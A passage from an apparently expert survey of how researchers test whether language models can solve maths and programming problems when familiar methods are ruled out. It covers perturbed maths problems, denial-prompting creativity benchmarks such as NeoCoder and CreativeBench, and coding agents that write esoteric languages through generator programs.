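Later research strengthens the objection. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, guided by item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Performance dropped by an average of 21.73% across 23 models. Making problems harder can therefore cause a drop about as large as the one Huang and colleagues found, without any attempt to defeat a particular method. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the simple and hard versions from MATH-Perturb as a set of easier and harder problems to test a program that predicts how often a model will succeed.

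An experiment on reasoning models gives stronger evidence of inflexibility. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) added unusual conditions to 84 problems from MATH and AIME, another American competition. One language model proposed the conditions, a second filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest. In one problem, the new condition made the unknown z a positive real number, but reasoning models still treated it as a complex number. Jang and colleagues also altered some well-known puzzles. One described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

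They then limited how many tokens Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could use for reasoning before it had to answer. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The table gives the model's accuracy at each limit. Where the AIME and MATH limits differ, the AIME limit is listed first.

| Reasoning allowed | Original AIME | Altered AIME | Original MATH | Altered MATH |
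|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| 6,000 or 4,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% | 76.5% | 36.0% |
| 10,000 or 6,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% | 81.0% | 34.0% |
| No added limit | 72.8% | 29.6% | 85.5% | 30.6% |

More reasoning raised the scores on the original problems and lowered them on the altered ones. Extra difficulty can't easily explain the drop, because harder problems should benefit from more reasoning. With the shortest reasoning limit, the model scored higher on the altered AIME problems than on the originals. It seems to have used the new condition at first, then gone back to solving the familiar problem as it reasoned longer.

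Jang and colleagues tried to separate this from misunderstanding. A judge model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the new condition, much as Wu and colleagues used comprehension checks. Counting only answers that passed this check, Qwen3-235B, a larger model, solved 46% of the altered AIME problems with its reasoning mode off and 24% with it on.

Some of this may be a reasonable response to an odd question, since a person who reads a famous puzzle with one word changed might also suspect a misprint. Jang and colleagues tested hints telling Qwen3-32B to follow the problem as written. The most effective hint raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7% without lowering its score on the originals. The effect also varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 51% on the altered AIME problems without extended reasoning and 47% with it, a difference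 well within the margin of error for 34 problems.

### Newer models

Few scores on the hard set are available for newer models. Huang and colleagues later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to their leaderboard, but these also date from early 2025. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard*, a page that collects published scores, has entries from February 2026 with a best result of 56.3%. These results are well below o1-mini's earlier score and come from training experiments with older open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

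Related tests suggest that changes to a problem affected the best models much less by the end of 2025. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) changes only the wording of problems. With the new wording, GPT-5's score went from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.1% to 96.4%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost ten points. *RIDE* is a tougher test because it rewrites problems to make them harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on one set and 100% on the other both before and after the rewriting, but GPT-5 lost some accuracy.

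Evaluators still look for fragile successes in smaller models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts only from problems that a model solves every time, so that a lucky first success isn't mistaken for an ability that later disappeared. It compares each problem with several kinds of rewrite. One kind adds a contradictory premise, so the correct response is that no solution exists. A success counts as "robust" if the worst rewrite lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points and as "spurious" if it lowers accuracy by 25 or more. Using the worst result can make a success look more fragile than it is, because some rewrite will probably score low by chance even if none of them affects the model.

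### Ruling out the answer a model gives by default

Huang and colleagues assumed that a model would approach a problem the way its known solution does. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested the corresponding assumption before relying on it. They asked whether a language model can abandon its usual answer once the stated conditions rule that answer out. They see doing so as one step in the kind of leap Einstein made from Newton's theory of gravity to general relativity.

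Each of their problems gives part of a structure and asks the model to complete it. In the smallest one, a signal passes from an input stage through a hidden stage to an output stage. The input and output have one state each. The model has to decide how many states the hidden stage has, which of them the signal enters, and how an internal shuffle rearranges them. The design must obey three rules:

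- The shuffle leaves the entry state where it is.
- The shuffle makes no difference to the output.
- Shuffling twice puts every state back.

The simplest design has one hidden state and a shuffle that does nothing, but the problem also requires the shuffle to move something. It limits the hidden stage to three states as well. The shuffle can't move the entry state, and doing it twice must restore the original order, so it has to swap two other states. With the entry state, that makes three, the maximum, so the design is complete. Any other correct answer is the same design with different names for the states.

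An exhaustive search confirms this. Counting different labellings separately, 25 designs with up to four hidden states obey the three rules. Only three meet both requirements, and these differ only in how their states are labelled. A random choice among the 25 would therefore be right 12% of the time.

Shi and colleagues call the simplest design a *canonical completion*. They compute it with the left and right Kan extensions, two constructions from category theory that fill in the missing part from the given data, ignoring the further requirements. In a chain like this one, the left extension makes the hidden stage a copy of the input, and the right extension makes it a copy of the output. Here the input and output have one state each, so both extensions give the one-state design.

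Every problem in the test must have a solution, exclude both canonical completions, and have only one correct answer apart from changes of name. For small problems, a program verifies this by listing every possible completion up to a size limit and checking each one. For longer chains, which have several hidden stages, Shi and colleagues proved a theorem that describes the correct answer and counts the alternatives without listing them. Because at least one solution provably remains, the test meets the condition for a fair ablation set out for planning tasks.

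Shi and colleagues gave the models three versions of each problem. The first replaces the further requirements with neutral filler, to test whether the canonical completion is the model's default answer. They call this the "ablated twin" because they have removed the requirements, but it serves as the default version of the task. The second includes the requirements, which rule out the canonical completion. The third is a control, with a different requirement that makes the canonical completion the only correct answer.

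The test covered 14 models and 259 problems. The table shows eight of the models on the basic set of nine problems.

| Model | Canonical answer without the requirements | Correct with the requirements | Correct on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 97% | 100% |
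| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 19% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 1% | 100% |

The first three models had a clear default and switched to another answer when the requirements ruled it out. Together they returned a canonical answer in 106 of 108 trials without the requirements, and a correct one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Two of the open models also did well on longer chains, where gpt-oss 20B was right 93% of the time and Qwen3 32B 89%.

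Across all the runs, only one of 13,300 answers was canonical when the requirements ruled that out. This figure doesn't show how many of the other answers were correct. Llama 3.3 70B almost never gave the canonical answer on the basic problems, with or without the requirements, and its other answers were nearly all wrong. On a second set of problems, where the two Kan extensions differ, it gave a canonical answer in 258 of 420 trials without the requirements. With them, it gave a canonical answer in only one of 560 trials and a correct answer in only six, so it would have scored highly on a test that recorded only whether a model had dropped its usual answer.

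Other models failed because they reached the length limit. The eight open models that reason before answering broke a rule in only 81 of 9,664 constrained answers, but they hit the limit in 3,291. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, correct answers on the basic set rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. Jang and colleagues had found that longer reasoning hurt Qwen3-32B on their altered problems, but they made the model answer when it reached the limit, whereas Shi and colleagues counted an unfinished answer as wrong. An evaluator who sets a tight limit can therefore mistake a need for longer reasoning on the ablated version for a lack of depth.

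These results look far better than those on MATH-Perturb, but the tests differ. Shi and colleagues tell the model outright that the shuffle must do something, which rules out the simplest design. On MATH-Perturb, the model has to notice for itself that the old method no longer works. The models Shi and colleagues tested are also more than a year newer. They suggest comparing direct and indirect ways of excluding the default, which would help show how much the explicit statement matters.

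Here too, the versions differ in difficulty. The control has the same data and answer format as the constrained problem, so passing it shows that a model understands the task. But its correct answer is smaller and simpler than the constrained problem's. The problems are also easy for a conventional program, which generated and checked each of the small ones in at most 2.1 seconds.

Finally, the requirements rule out the canonical answer, but the method that finds it may still work. A model could try possible designs from the smallest upwards and stop at the first that fits. The same procedure would give the canonical answer without the requirements and the correct answer with them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows which structure a model returns, not how the model found it.

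### Asking for a different solution

Evaluators can also leave a problem unchanged and ask the model for a second method. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) introduced CreativeMath, a dataset for testing whether a model can solve a problem differently from the solutions it has been shown. Models varied widely in their ability to produce solutions that were new as well as correct.

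*DeepMath-Creative* (2025) tests creativity differently, using problems in algebra, geometry, analysis and other fields that require a construction. Models did reasonably well on the easier problems and much worse on the more complex ones. The DeepMath team suggests that the successes came from recombining memorised patterns. However, a model with real creative ability would probably also score lower on more complex problems, so the drop doesn't show whether the models were creative or relying on memory. CreativeMath has the advantage of keeping the problem fixed.

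Its drawback is that someone must decide what counts as a different solution. In the range problem with denominator x, one solver might find the edges of the gap with an inequality and another with calculus, by finding where the curve turns. A grader could count these as two methods, or as one because both find the smallest value of x + 2/x. The same model's score would therefore depend on how strict the grader is.

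## Programming problems with the usual technique forbidden

In programming, an evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by naming a technique that the next solution must not use. Lu, Wang and colleagues turned this into a procedure called *denial prompting*, which they first published in 2024 and describe in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2025). In CreativeMath, the model only has to find a solution that differs from the ones it is shown, whereas denial prompting bans one technique at a time and keeps the earlier bans in place.

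### Denial prompting step by step

The procedure starts with a problem and an empty list of bans, C₀. It then repeats three steps:

1. The model receives the problem with the current list of bans, Cₜ, and writes a solution.
2. A detector, which is also a language model, names the techniques in that solution.
3. The procedure adds one of those techniques, τ, to the list, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {τ}.

A technique may be an algorithm such as binary search, a data structure such as a hashmap (a table that looks up values by key), or a piece of syntax such as a while loop. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a problem from the resulting dataset that asks the solver to split 2n integers into n pairs without using hashmaps or while loops.

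An invented problem of the same kind shows how the bans build up. The program receives a list of numbers and must decide whether the whole list can be split into pairs of equal numbers. For 4, 7, 4, 7, the answer is yes.

| Bans so far | A solution that still works | Next ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count each number in a hashmap and check that every count is even | Hashmap |
| 1 | Sort the list and compare the numbers two at a time in a while loop | While loop |
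| 2 | Sort the list and make the same comparisons in a for loop | Sorting |
| 3 | Go through the list with a set, adding each number if it is absent and removing it if it is present; the set must end up empty | Set |
| 4 | For each number in a for loop, count its copies in the whole list | For loop |
| 5 | Match the first number with an equal one, remove both, and call the same function on the rest | – |

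Some of these bans are much harder to work around than others. The programmer needs a new method to replace a hashmap but can get around the ban on while loops by writing the same loop with a different keyword, so a model that solves the problem under five bans hasn't necessarily shown five methods. The later solutions are also slower, because counting the copies of every number means going through the list once per number. On a long list, a model could fail the fourth round because its program runs out of time, even though its method is correct.

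The first ban is ambiguous too. A Python set uses the same hashing as a hashmap, so a strict detector might reject the solution in the fourth row. Hou and colleagues' list of techniques for human annotators has separate boxes for "hashmap" and "dictionary", although a dictionary is Python's hashmap.

### NeoCoder and NeoGauge

Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University applied the procedure to problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, to create a dataset called NeoCoder. Their code release, JHU-CLSP's *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, contains 199 problems with up to five banned techniques each, 30 human solutions per problem, and the techniques GPT-4 detected in those solutions. The source spreadsheet is labelled 800, the lowest difficulty rating on Codeforces, so most of the difficulty should come from the bans.

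The bans came from GPT-4's solutions, and every other model faced the same bans. A ban on GPT-4's usual technique may therefore still allow another model's usual method. The steps in the release also don't include a check that a correct solution is still possible after each new ban.

The score, NeoGauge, combines correctness under the bans with novelty. For the solution to problem i after t bans, let cᵢ be 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if not, and let fᵢ be 1 if it uses no banned technique and 0 if it does. Let Tᵢ be the set of techniques in the solution and Hᵢ the set of techniques in the human solutions. For n problems, the two parts are

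convergent(t) = (1/n) Σ cᵢfᵢ

divergent(t) = (1/n) Σ |Tᵢ \ Hᵢ| / |Tᵢ|

The convergent part is the proportion of solutions that are correct and obey every ban, as *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025), which reuses NeoCoder, also describes it. The divergent part is the average share of techniques that none of the human solutions used. NeoGauge multiplies the two for each solution before averaging:

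NeoGauge@t = (1/n) Σ cᵢfᵢ × |Tᵢ \ Hᵢ| / |Tᵢ|

Here is an invented example with four problems.

| Problem | Passes tests | Obeys bans | Techniques used | New to the human solutions | Novel share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Two of the four solutions are correct and avoid the banned techniques, so the convergent score is 0.5. The divergent score is the average of the novel shares, 0.25. NeoGauge is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625.

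The second solution gets no credit, although the model solved the problem without its usual technique. If 30 people have already used the obvious alternatives, a model that switches to one of them shows depth of capability but no novelty. Comparing the convergent score before any bans with the score after several is therefore a better way to measure depth. The divergent score also gives credit to the fourth solution, which doesn't work.

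In the original experiments, GPT-4 had the highest NeoGauge score, but Lu and colleagues judged it less creative than humans. The experiments may have understated its lead, since the bans targeted its own solutions. Methods for improving its reasoning, such as searching through many partial solutions or having the model correct itself, made no significant difference. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

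Hou and colleagues ran 17 later models, the newest from April 2025, on NeoCoder, but they used only the scores from before any technique was banned. Those scores measure how well the models solve ordinary problems and how unusual their solutions are, but not how the models perform once a technique is banned.

Denial prompting has had mixed results outside programming. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applied it to 250 examples each of story completion, poetry and practical problems from the MacGyver dataset. After each round, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the answer, and the next prompt banned them. Novelty, which here also accounts for quality, rose for stories and poems but fell significantly for the practical problems. A likely reason is that a practical problem may have only a few workable solutions, which the bans soon rule out, while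 a story can continue in many acceptable ways.

### How well the detector recognises techniques

Both parts of NeoGauge depend on the detector. If it reports a forbidden while loop that isn't in the code, a valid solution counts as a violation. If it reports a technique that appears in neither the code nor the human solutions, the model gets undeserved credit for novelty.

Hou and colleagues asked three annotators to identify the techniques in each of 60 solutions. The annotators agreed only moderately, even though the question sounds factual. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.471, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may disagree, for instance, about whether a loop that happens to take the best option each time is a "greedy algorithm".

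GPT-4.1 nevertheless passed Hou and colleagues' test for replacing a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others about as well as that person did. For NeoCoder, they measured the match by recall, the share of the techniques marked by people that the model also found. Recall doesn't penalise a detector for listing techniques that aren't there, the errors that cause valid solutions to be marked as violations. The result also doesn't cover GPT-4, which analysed the human solutions for the original release.

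### CreativeBench

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that checks whether each set of bans leaves a solution. One subset, CreativeBench-Explore, has 551 Python problems with bans on standard approaches. The other has 1,308 problems that test whether models can combine ideas from different areas of programming.

The construction starts from 196 difficult problems in an existing benchmark. One copy of GPT-4.1 analyses a working solution and proposes a ban that would invalidate it, such as forbidding Python's built-in sorting function. Another copy adapts the solution to obey the ban. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, tests whether the new program works, and a judge model checks whether it obeys all the bans so far.

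If the program fails either check, the solver gets feedback and may try again, up to about three attempts. If it succeeds, the new ban joins the list and the next round targets the new solution. If it never succeeds, the process stops for that problem. Each ban on the list therefore comes with a solution that obeys it, which meets the condition for a fair ablation as long as the tests and the judge are right. The process also limits the sets of bans to those GPT-4.1 could satisfy with repeated attempts and a solution to start from.

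Wang and colleagues then removed problems that GPT-4 solved in all five of its attempts, had GPT-4o audit the rest, and looked for near-duplicates. Three master's students in computer science reviewed 300 problems from the two subsets and found 89.1% of them valid. At that rate, about one problem in nine is faulty, so some failures are probably due to faulty problems rather than the model.

The models tested include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Qwen, all released by the end of 2025. A model gets credit for a problem only if its first answer is correct. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but scored below 60% on both subsets. On Explore, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 23.5% and Qwen2.5-7B solved 4.1%. Improving the prompt with an evolutionary search raised these to at most 27.9% and 5.2%. No pass rates are published for the same problems without the bans, so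 it's impossible to calculate how much of its success each model kept.

CreativeBench measures novelty by comparing a solution with one written without the bans. The novelty score is the distance between numerical representations of the two programs plus the proportion of four-character sequences they don't share. Renaming one variable changes the distance by 0.0008, while the average distance between different models' solutions to the same problem is 0.081, so trivial edits add little to the score. The overall creativity score is the average of correctness times novelty.

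Dividing the creativity score by the pass rate gives the average novelty of the solutions that worked. This is about 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.63 for all its solutions, and about 0.36 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.47 for all its solutions. Qwen's few successes were, on average, closer to the ordinary solution than its failures were, perhaps because it succeeded mainly where the bans required little change.

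This affects one of Wang and colleagues' main conclusions. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models solved more problems, but the novelty of their programs fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models stick more closely to common patterns. But the novelty average includes wrong programs, and a small model's broken code can differ from the standard solution without containing a new idea.

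Turning on a model's reasoning mode improved results on Explore but hardly affected the other subset. Jang and colleagues found the opposite on altered mathematics problems, where longer reasoning led a model to revert to the familiar version. The results may differ because a ban tells the model explicitly which method to avoid.

### Two solutions that test the rules

Wang and colleagues present two solutions as examples of creativity under bans. Both raise doubts about how the benchmark judges success.

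The first problem asks how many hamburgers a cook can make from the ingredients in the kitchen and a budget for buying more. The cost never falls as the number of hamburgers rises, so the usual solution is a binary search, which repeatedly checks whether the cook can afford a given number and halves the remaining range. With binary search banned, the model first calculated what was meant to be an upper limit. It then planned to move down from that limit in steps shrinking from 10¹² to 1 until the cost fit the budget.

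Wang and colleagues call this a clear departure from the usual method, but the published code is wrong. Suppose a hamburger needs one piece of bread and one sausage, each costing 1. The kitchen has 10 pieces of bread and no sausages, and the budget is 10. The cook can buy 10 sausages and make 10 hamburgers. The code sets its limit by adding the number of hamburgers possible without shopping (0) to the number the budget would cover if every ingredient had to be bought (5). It finds that the cook can afford 5 and returns that number.

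The same thing happens with any ordinary prices. Leftover ingredients can only make the extra hamburgers cheaper, so the cook can always afford the supposed upper limit. The code returns that limit immediately, and the search that replaced binary search never runs. Either the tests for this problem don't expose the error, or Wang and colleagues chose an example that would fail the tests.

The second problem asks for a table that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. It bans loops, Python's usual formatting tools and early exits from the function. It also bans the formula 5 × (F − 32) / 9 and "any direct equivalent". Qwen2.5-72B replaced the loop with a function that prints one row and then calls itself for the next, and it replaced 5/9 with the equal sum 1/3 + 2/9.

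Wang and colleagues say the model showed mathematical insight and kept to the letter of the ban. Yet their instructions to the judge model give "recursion that mimics a loop" as an example of a violation, and multiplying by 1/3 + 2/9 looks like a direct equivalent of multiplying by 5/9. The solution therefore breaks two of the four bans on a strict reading. Even on a lenient reading, under which it obeys them all, the model has only rewritten the method it used before.

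Measured against human labels, the judge model had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%. If these figures refer to solutions labelled as compliant, about 6 in 100 solutions that the judge approves break a ban, and it rejects 9 in 100 that comply. These errors are small compared with the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen2.5-7B, but they could change the order of models with similar scores.

### Disobedience or inability

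A model that fails a programming problem when the usual technique is forbidden may have used that technique anyway, or it may have no other method. Checking both whether the program is correct and whether it avoids the technique gives four possible results.

| | Obeys the ban | Breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the tests** | The model has another method | The model has the banned method and may have others |
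| **Fails the tests** | The model tried another method without success | The model failed even with the banned method |

NeoCoder's convergent score counts only the first of these four results as a success and treats the other three alike. The release tests correctness and detects techniques in separate steps, so an evaluator could count each result separately. CreativeBench also has separate checks, since the sandbox runs the code and the judge model reads it. But Wang and colleagues publish only one pass rate for each model, so readers can't tell from it whether a weak model lacks alternatives or ignores bans.

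Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models break programming rules, to find out whether a terse notation for the rules works as well as full sentences. The wording made no detectable difference, and the type of rule mattered more. Tang gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, and marked two of the six in advance as contrary to what a model would do by default. In each of the 247 complete runs, one model designed the program, another wrote it and a third reviewed it.

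| Rule | Opposes a default | Violations in 247 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styling or dependency ban | Yes | 26 | 10.5% |
| Ban on an implementation method | Yes | 20 | 8.1% |
| Program structure | No | 1 | 0.4% |
| Language, output format, permitted dependencies | No | 0 | 0% |

Tang attributes 36 of the 47 violations to "default bias", meaning that the model reverted to its usual pattern. All 36 involved web page styling. The rules required CSS Modules, which keep the styling in a separate file, but the models wrote it directly into the program in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on another. Models broke the other bans on defaults at most 10 times in about 450 checks. The averages of 8% and 10% therefore combine two bans that models usually broke with many that they nearly always obeyed.

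Even these 36 violations may not all be disobedience. In the task with 17 violations, another rule required the whole program to be in one file, which conflicts with the rule to keep the styling in a separate file. Tang sets aside five violations as contested for this reason, but every run of that task had the same conflict, so the models in the other 17 may also have been choosing between incompatible rules. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 17 and 5 add up to more than the 21 runs.

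A follow-up test gave Claude Opus eight bans that didn't involve styling, with nine runs for each. The model never broke seven of them, including bans on Python's standard tools for logging and file paths. It broke the eighth in every run. That rule banned urllib, a standard Python library for working with web addresses, and required the model to connect to the network with a lower-level tool. The model used that tool, but it also imported a part of urllib that splits an address into its components.

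This looks more like disobedience than inability, because splitting an address takes only a few lines of ordinary code. Tang acknowledges that the ban may also have been too broad. A programmer could read it as applying only to the parts of urllib that connect to the network.

Tang's experience also shows how easily a detector can overcount violations. The first count was 73, but 26 were scoring errors. Tang used fixed rules that searched the code for certain patterns, and they sometimes matched words in comments or counted a variable's name as a library. A review covered all 67 violations that remained after the first correction, but only 30 of the roughly 1,400 passes, so it was much more likely to find false alarms than missed violations. By contrast, when the models that reviewed the programs disagreed with the fixed rules, they were too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times.

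On this evidence, rule-breaking alone is unlikely to explain a large loss of accuracy across many different bans. But Tang scored only whether the code followed the rules, not whether it worked. A model can easily switch to another logging method, whereas a ban in NeoCoder or CreativeBench may remove the only method it can get right. Models may break the rules more often when following them would make the code fail.

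A set of bans can also leave a problem with no solution, and models often don't point this out. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 open-weight models programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a package that doesn't exist. The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of these requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that did have a solution. An evaluator should therefore take seriously a model's claim that the bans have made a problem impossible, but the fact that a model writes code is not evidence that a solution exists.

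## Programming tasks in unfamiliar languages

Requiring a model to answer in a programming language that hardly anyone uses removes far more than a ban on hashmaps or binary search, because the model can no longer rely on the code it usually writes. *Esoteric* languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles, suit this test because they can express any computation but offer little existing code for a model to have learned from. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents on four of these languages, using problems from *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a benchmark built to test models without the tools that agents have.

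### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Brainfuck, the best known of these languages, has eight one-character commands. A program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands + and - add or subtract one, > and < move the pointer, and square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell reaches 0. The other two commands read and write a single character.

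Python adds two numbers with `a + b`. Brainfuck can do it with `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from the current cell and adds one to the cell to its right on each pass. If the two cells start at 5 and 7, the right cell holds 12 after five passes.

In the benchmark's version of this problem, the program must read "5 7" and print "12", which takes more work. Brainfuck reads the character "5" as its code, 53. Printing a cell that holds 12 produces the character with code 12, not the digits 1 and 2. Larger totals don't fit in one cell, and some inputs are negative. The algorithm is still to read two numbers, add them and print the total, but the programmer has to write each step that Python has built in.

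Moving the problem into Brainfuck therefore removes familiar code but also adds work, and either change could cause a low score. A little-known language with ordinary numbers and functions would better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, observe that models' coding ability typically falls sharply in unfamiliar languages, and they study how a model can learn such a language while working in it.

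### The gap without tools

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, ranging from printing "Hello World" to converting Roman numerals, in four difficulty levels of 20. Models had to solve them in five languages, each with at least 1,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. Besides Brainfuck, these were:

- Befunge-98, which lays out commands on a grid and can run them in four directions
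- Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays
- Unlambda, which has functions but no variables
- Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning

The models received documentation for the language with each problem. In some conditions they also saw three worked programs, or got error reports and up to five chances to revise. A solution counted only if its output exactly matched the expected output on all six tests. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each model solved in each rare language, under its best condition for that language.

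| Model | Python | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Shakespeare | Unlambda | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every success in a rare language was at the easiest level. In Brainfuck, most of the failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong output, so the models were better at writing valid code than at making it compute the right answer. It isn't clear which OpenAI model the top row describes, because the March version of the paper lists the same rare-language scores for GPT-5.2.

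Sharma and Chopra took the models' complete failure above the easiest level as a sign of "fundamental limitations". The Whitespace results suggest a more mundane cause for at least some of the failures. The prompt included Whitespace programs that solved three of the 80 test problems, yet no model solved even those three. Copying a program from the prompt requires no reasoning about the language, so these failures must have another cause. Sharma and Chopra found that models surrounded their code with visible text even when told not to, and they report that the interpreter rejected it. That report seems to conflict with their description of Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters.

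### The gap with tools

*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* had already compared ordinary prompting with agentic coding tools on four other rare languages. Sharma and colleagues gave six agents the EsoLang-Bench problems in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, with a shell and a folder that kept its files between problems. It could run programs locally without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem for hidden tests. The table again shows problems solved out of 80.

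| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Whitespace, which no model could use before, became the easiest of the four languages. GPT-5.4's results also show that nearly all the problems can be solved in each of these languages. Sharma and Chopra had written solutions for most of the problems but not all, so these results fill most of the gap in their evidence that the test is fair.

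The same six models score within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in Python projects. Averaged over the four rare languages, their scores range from 11% to nearly 100%. The gap between models also depends on the language. Opus and Sonnet tied on Befunge-98, but Opus solved more than five times as many problems as Sonnet in Brainfuck.

When Sharma and colleagues repeated the sessions, no count varied by more than two problems. However, the 80 results within a session depend on one another, because an agent can reuse code it saved on any earlier problem.

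### How Opus solved the addition problem

The fourth problem in the Brainfuck session was to add two integers. Opus first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six hidden tests. Sharma and colleagues use the term *metaprogramming* for writing a program that generates the needed program.

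The Python program, or generator, works like a small compiler. Opus wrote Python functions for simple operations such as clearing a cell, copying one cell to another or checking whether a cell holds a certain value. Each function writes out the Brainfuck symbols for its operation and keeps track of the pointer. Opus could then plan with named cells instead of counting the arrows that move the pointer.

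With these functions, Opus could store a number as one decimal digit per cell, with an extra cell for the sign. The generated program added the digits from right to left and carried, as people do on paper, so it could handle totals above 255. If the output was wrong, Opus could correct a Python function and generate the program again, without searching through thousands of symbols for the mistake. It used the same functions to solve the next problem, multiplication.

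In another recorded session, Opus decided to write a generator as soon as it read the addition problem. Its first version failed because totals overflowed the cells and the code didn't handle negative numbers. GPT-5.4's generator had much the same structure, with named cells, functions for moving and copying values, and decimal arithmetic built on top.

### Taking the generator away

Sharma and colleagues then removed this path too, by making the two strongest agents write each rare language directly, without the shell or any other tool that could run a generator. In separate runs, they allowed generators but specified the language the agent had to write them in. The table gives the Brainfuck results out of 80. Its last column compares direct writing with the Python generator.

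| Agent's model | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | Direct writing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 | 42% |

A ban on Python alone would have changed little, because agents had an alternative. Removing generators altogether more than halved both scores. Part of that drop may come from losing the shell, which an agent can also use to run batches of tests or work out the expected answers.

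The ban also lowered scores sharply on Befunge-98 but barely affected those on Whitespace and Shakespeare. Sharma and colleagues explain that the agents solve problems in the latter two languages without building a generator. Yet they describe Opus writing an 84-line generator for Whitespace before attempting its first problem. If that was its usual method, Whitespace is the study's best example of depth of capability, since Opus solved nearly as many problems without it.

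### Giving the method to weaker agents

To find out what the weaker agents lacked, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them help based on Opus's sessions. In one condition, the agents received written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally and repair the parts instead of the output. In another, they received the same advice and a small Python library. The library included functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers in Brainfuck, and a simulator for testing Befunge-98 programs. It contained no solutions to the test problems.

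The advice alone made little difference. The table compares the number of problems solved without help and with the library.

| Agent's model | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, library | Befunge-98, no help | Befunge-98, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 53 | 11 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | Little change | 4 | Little change |

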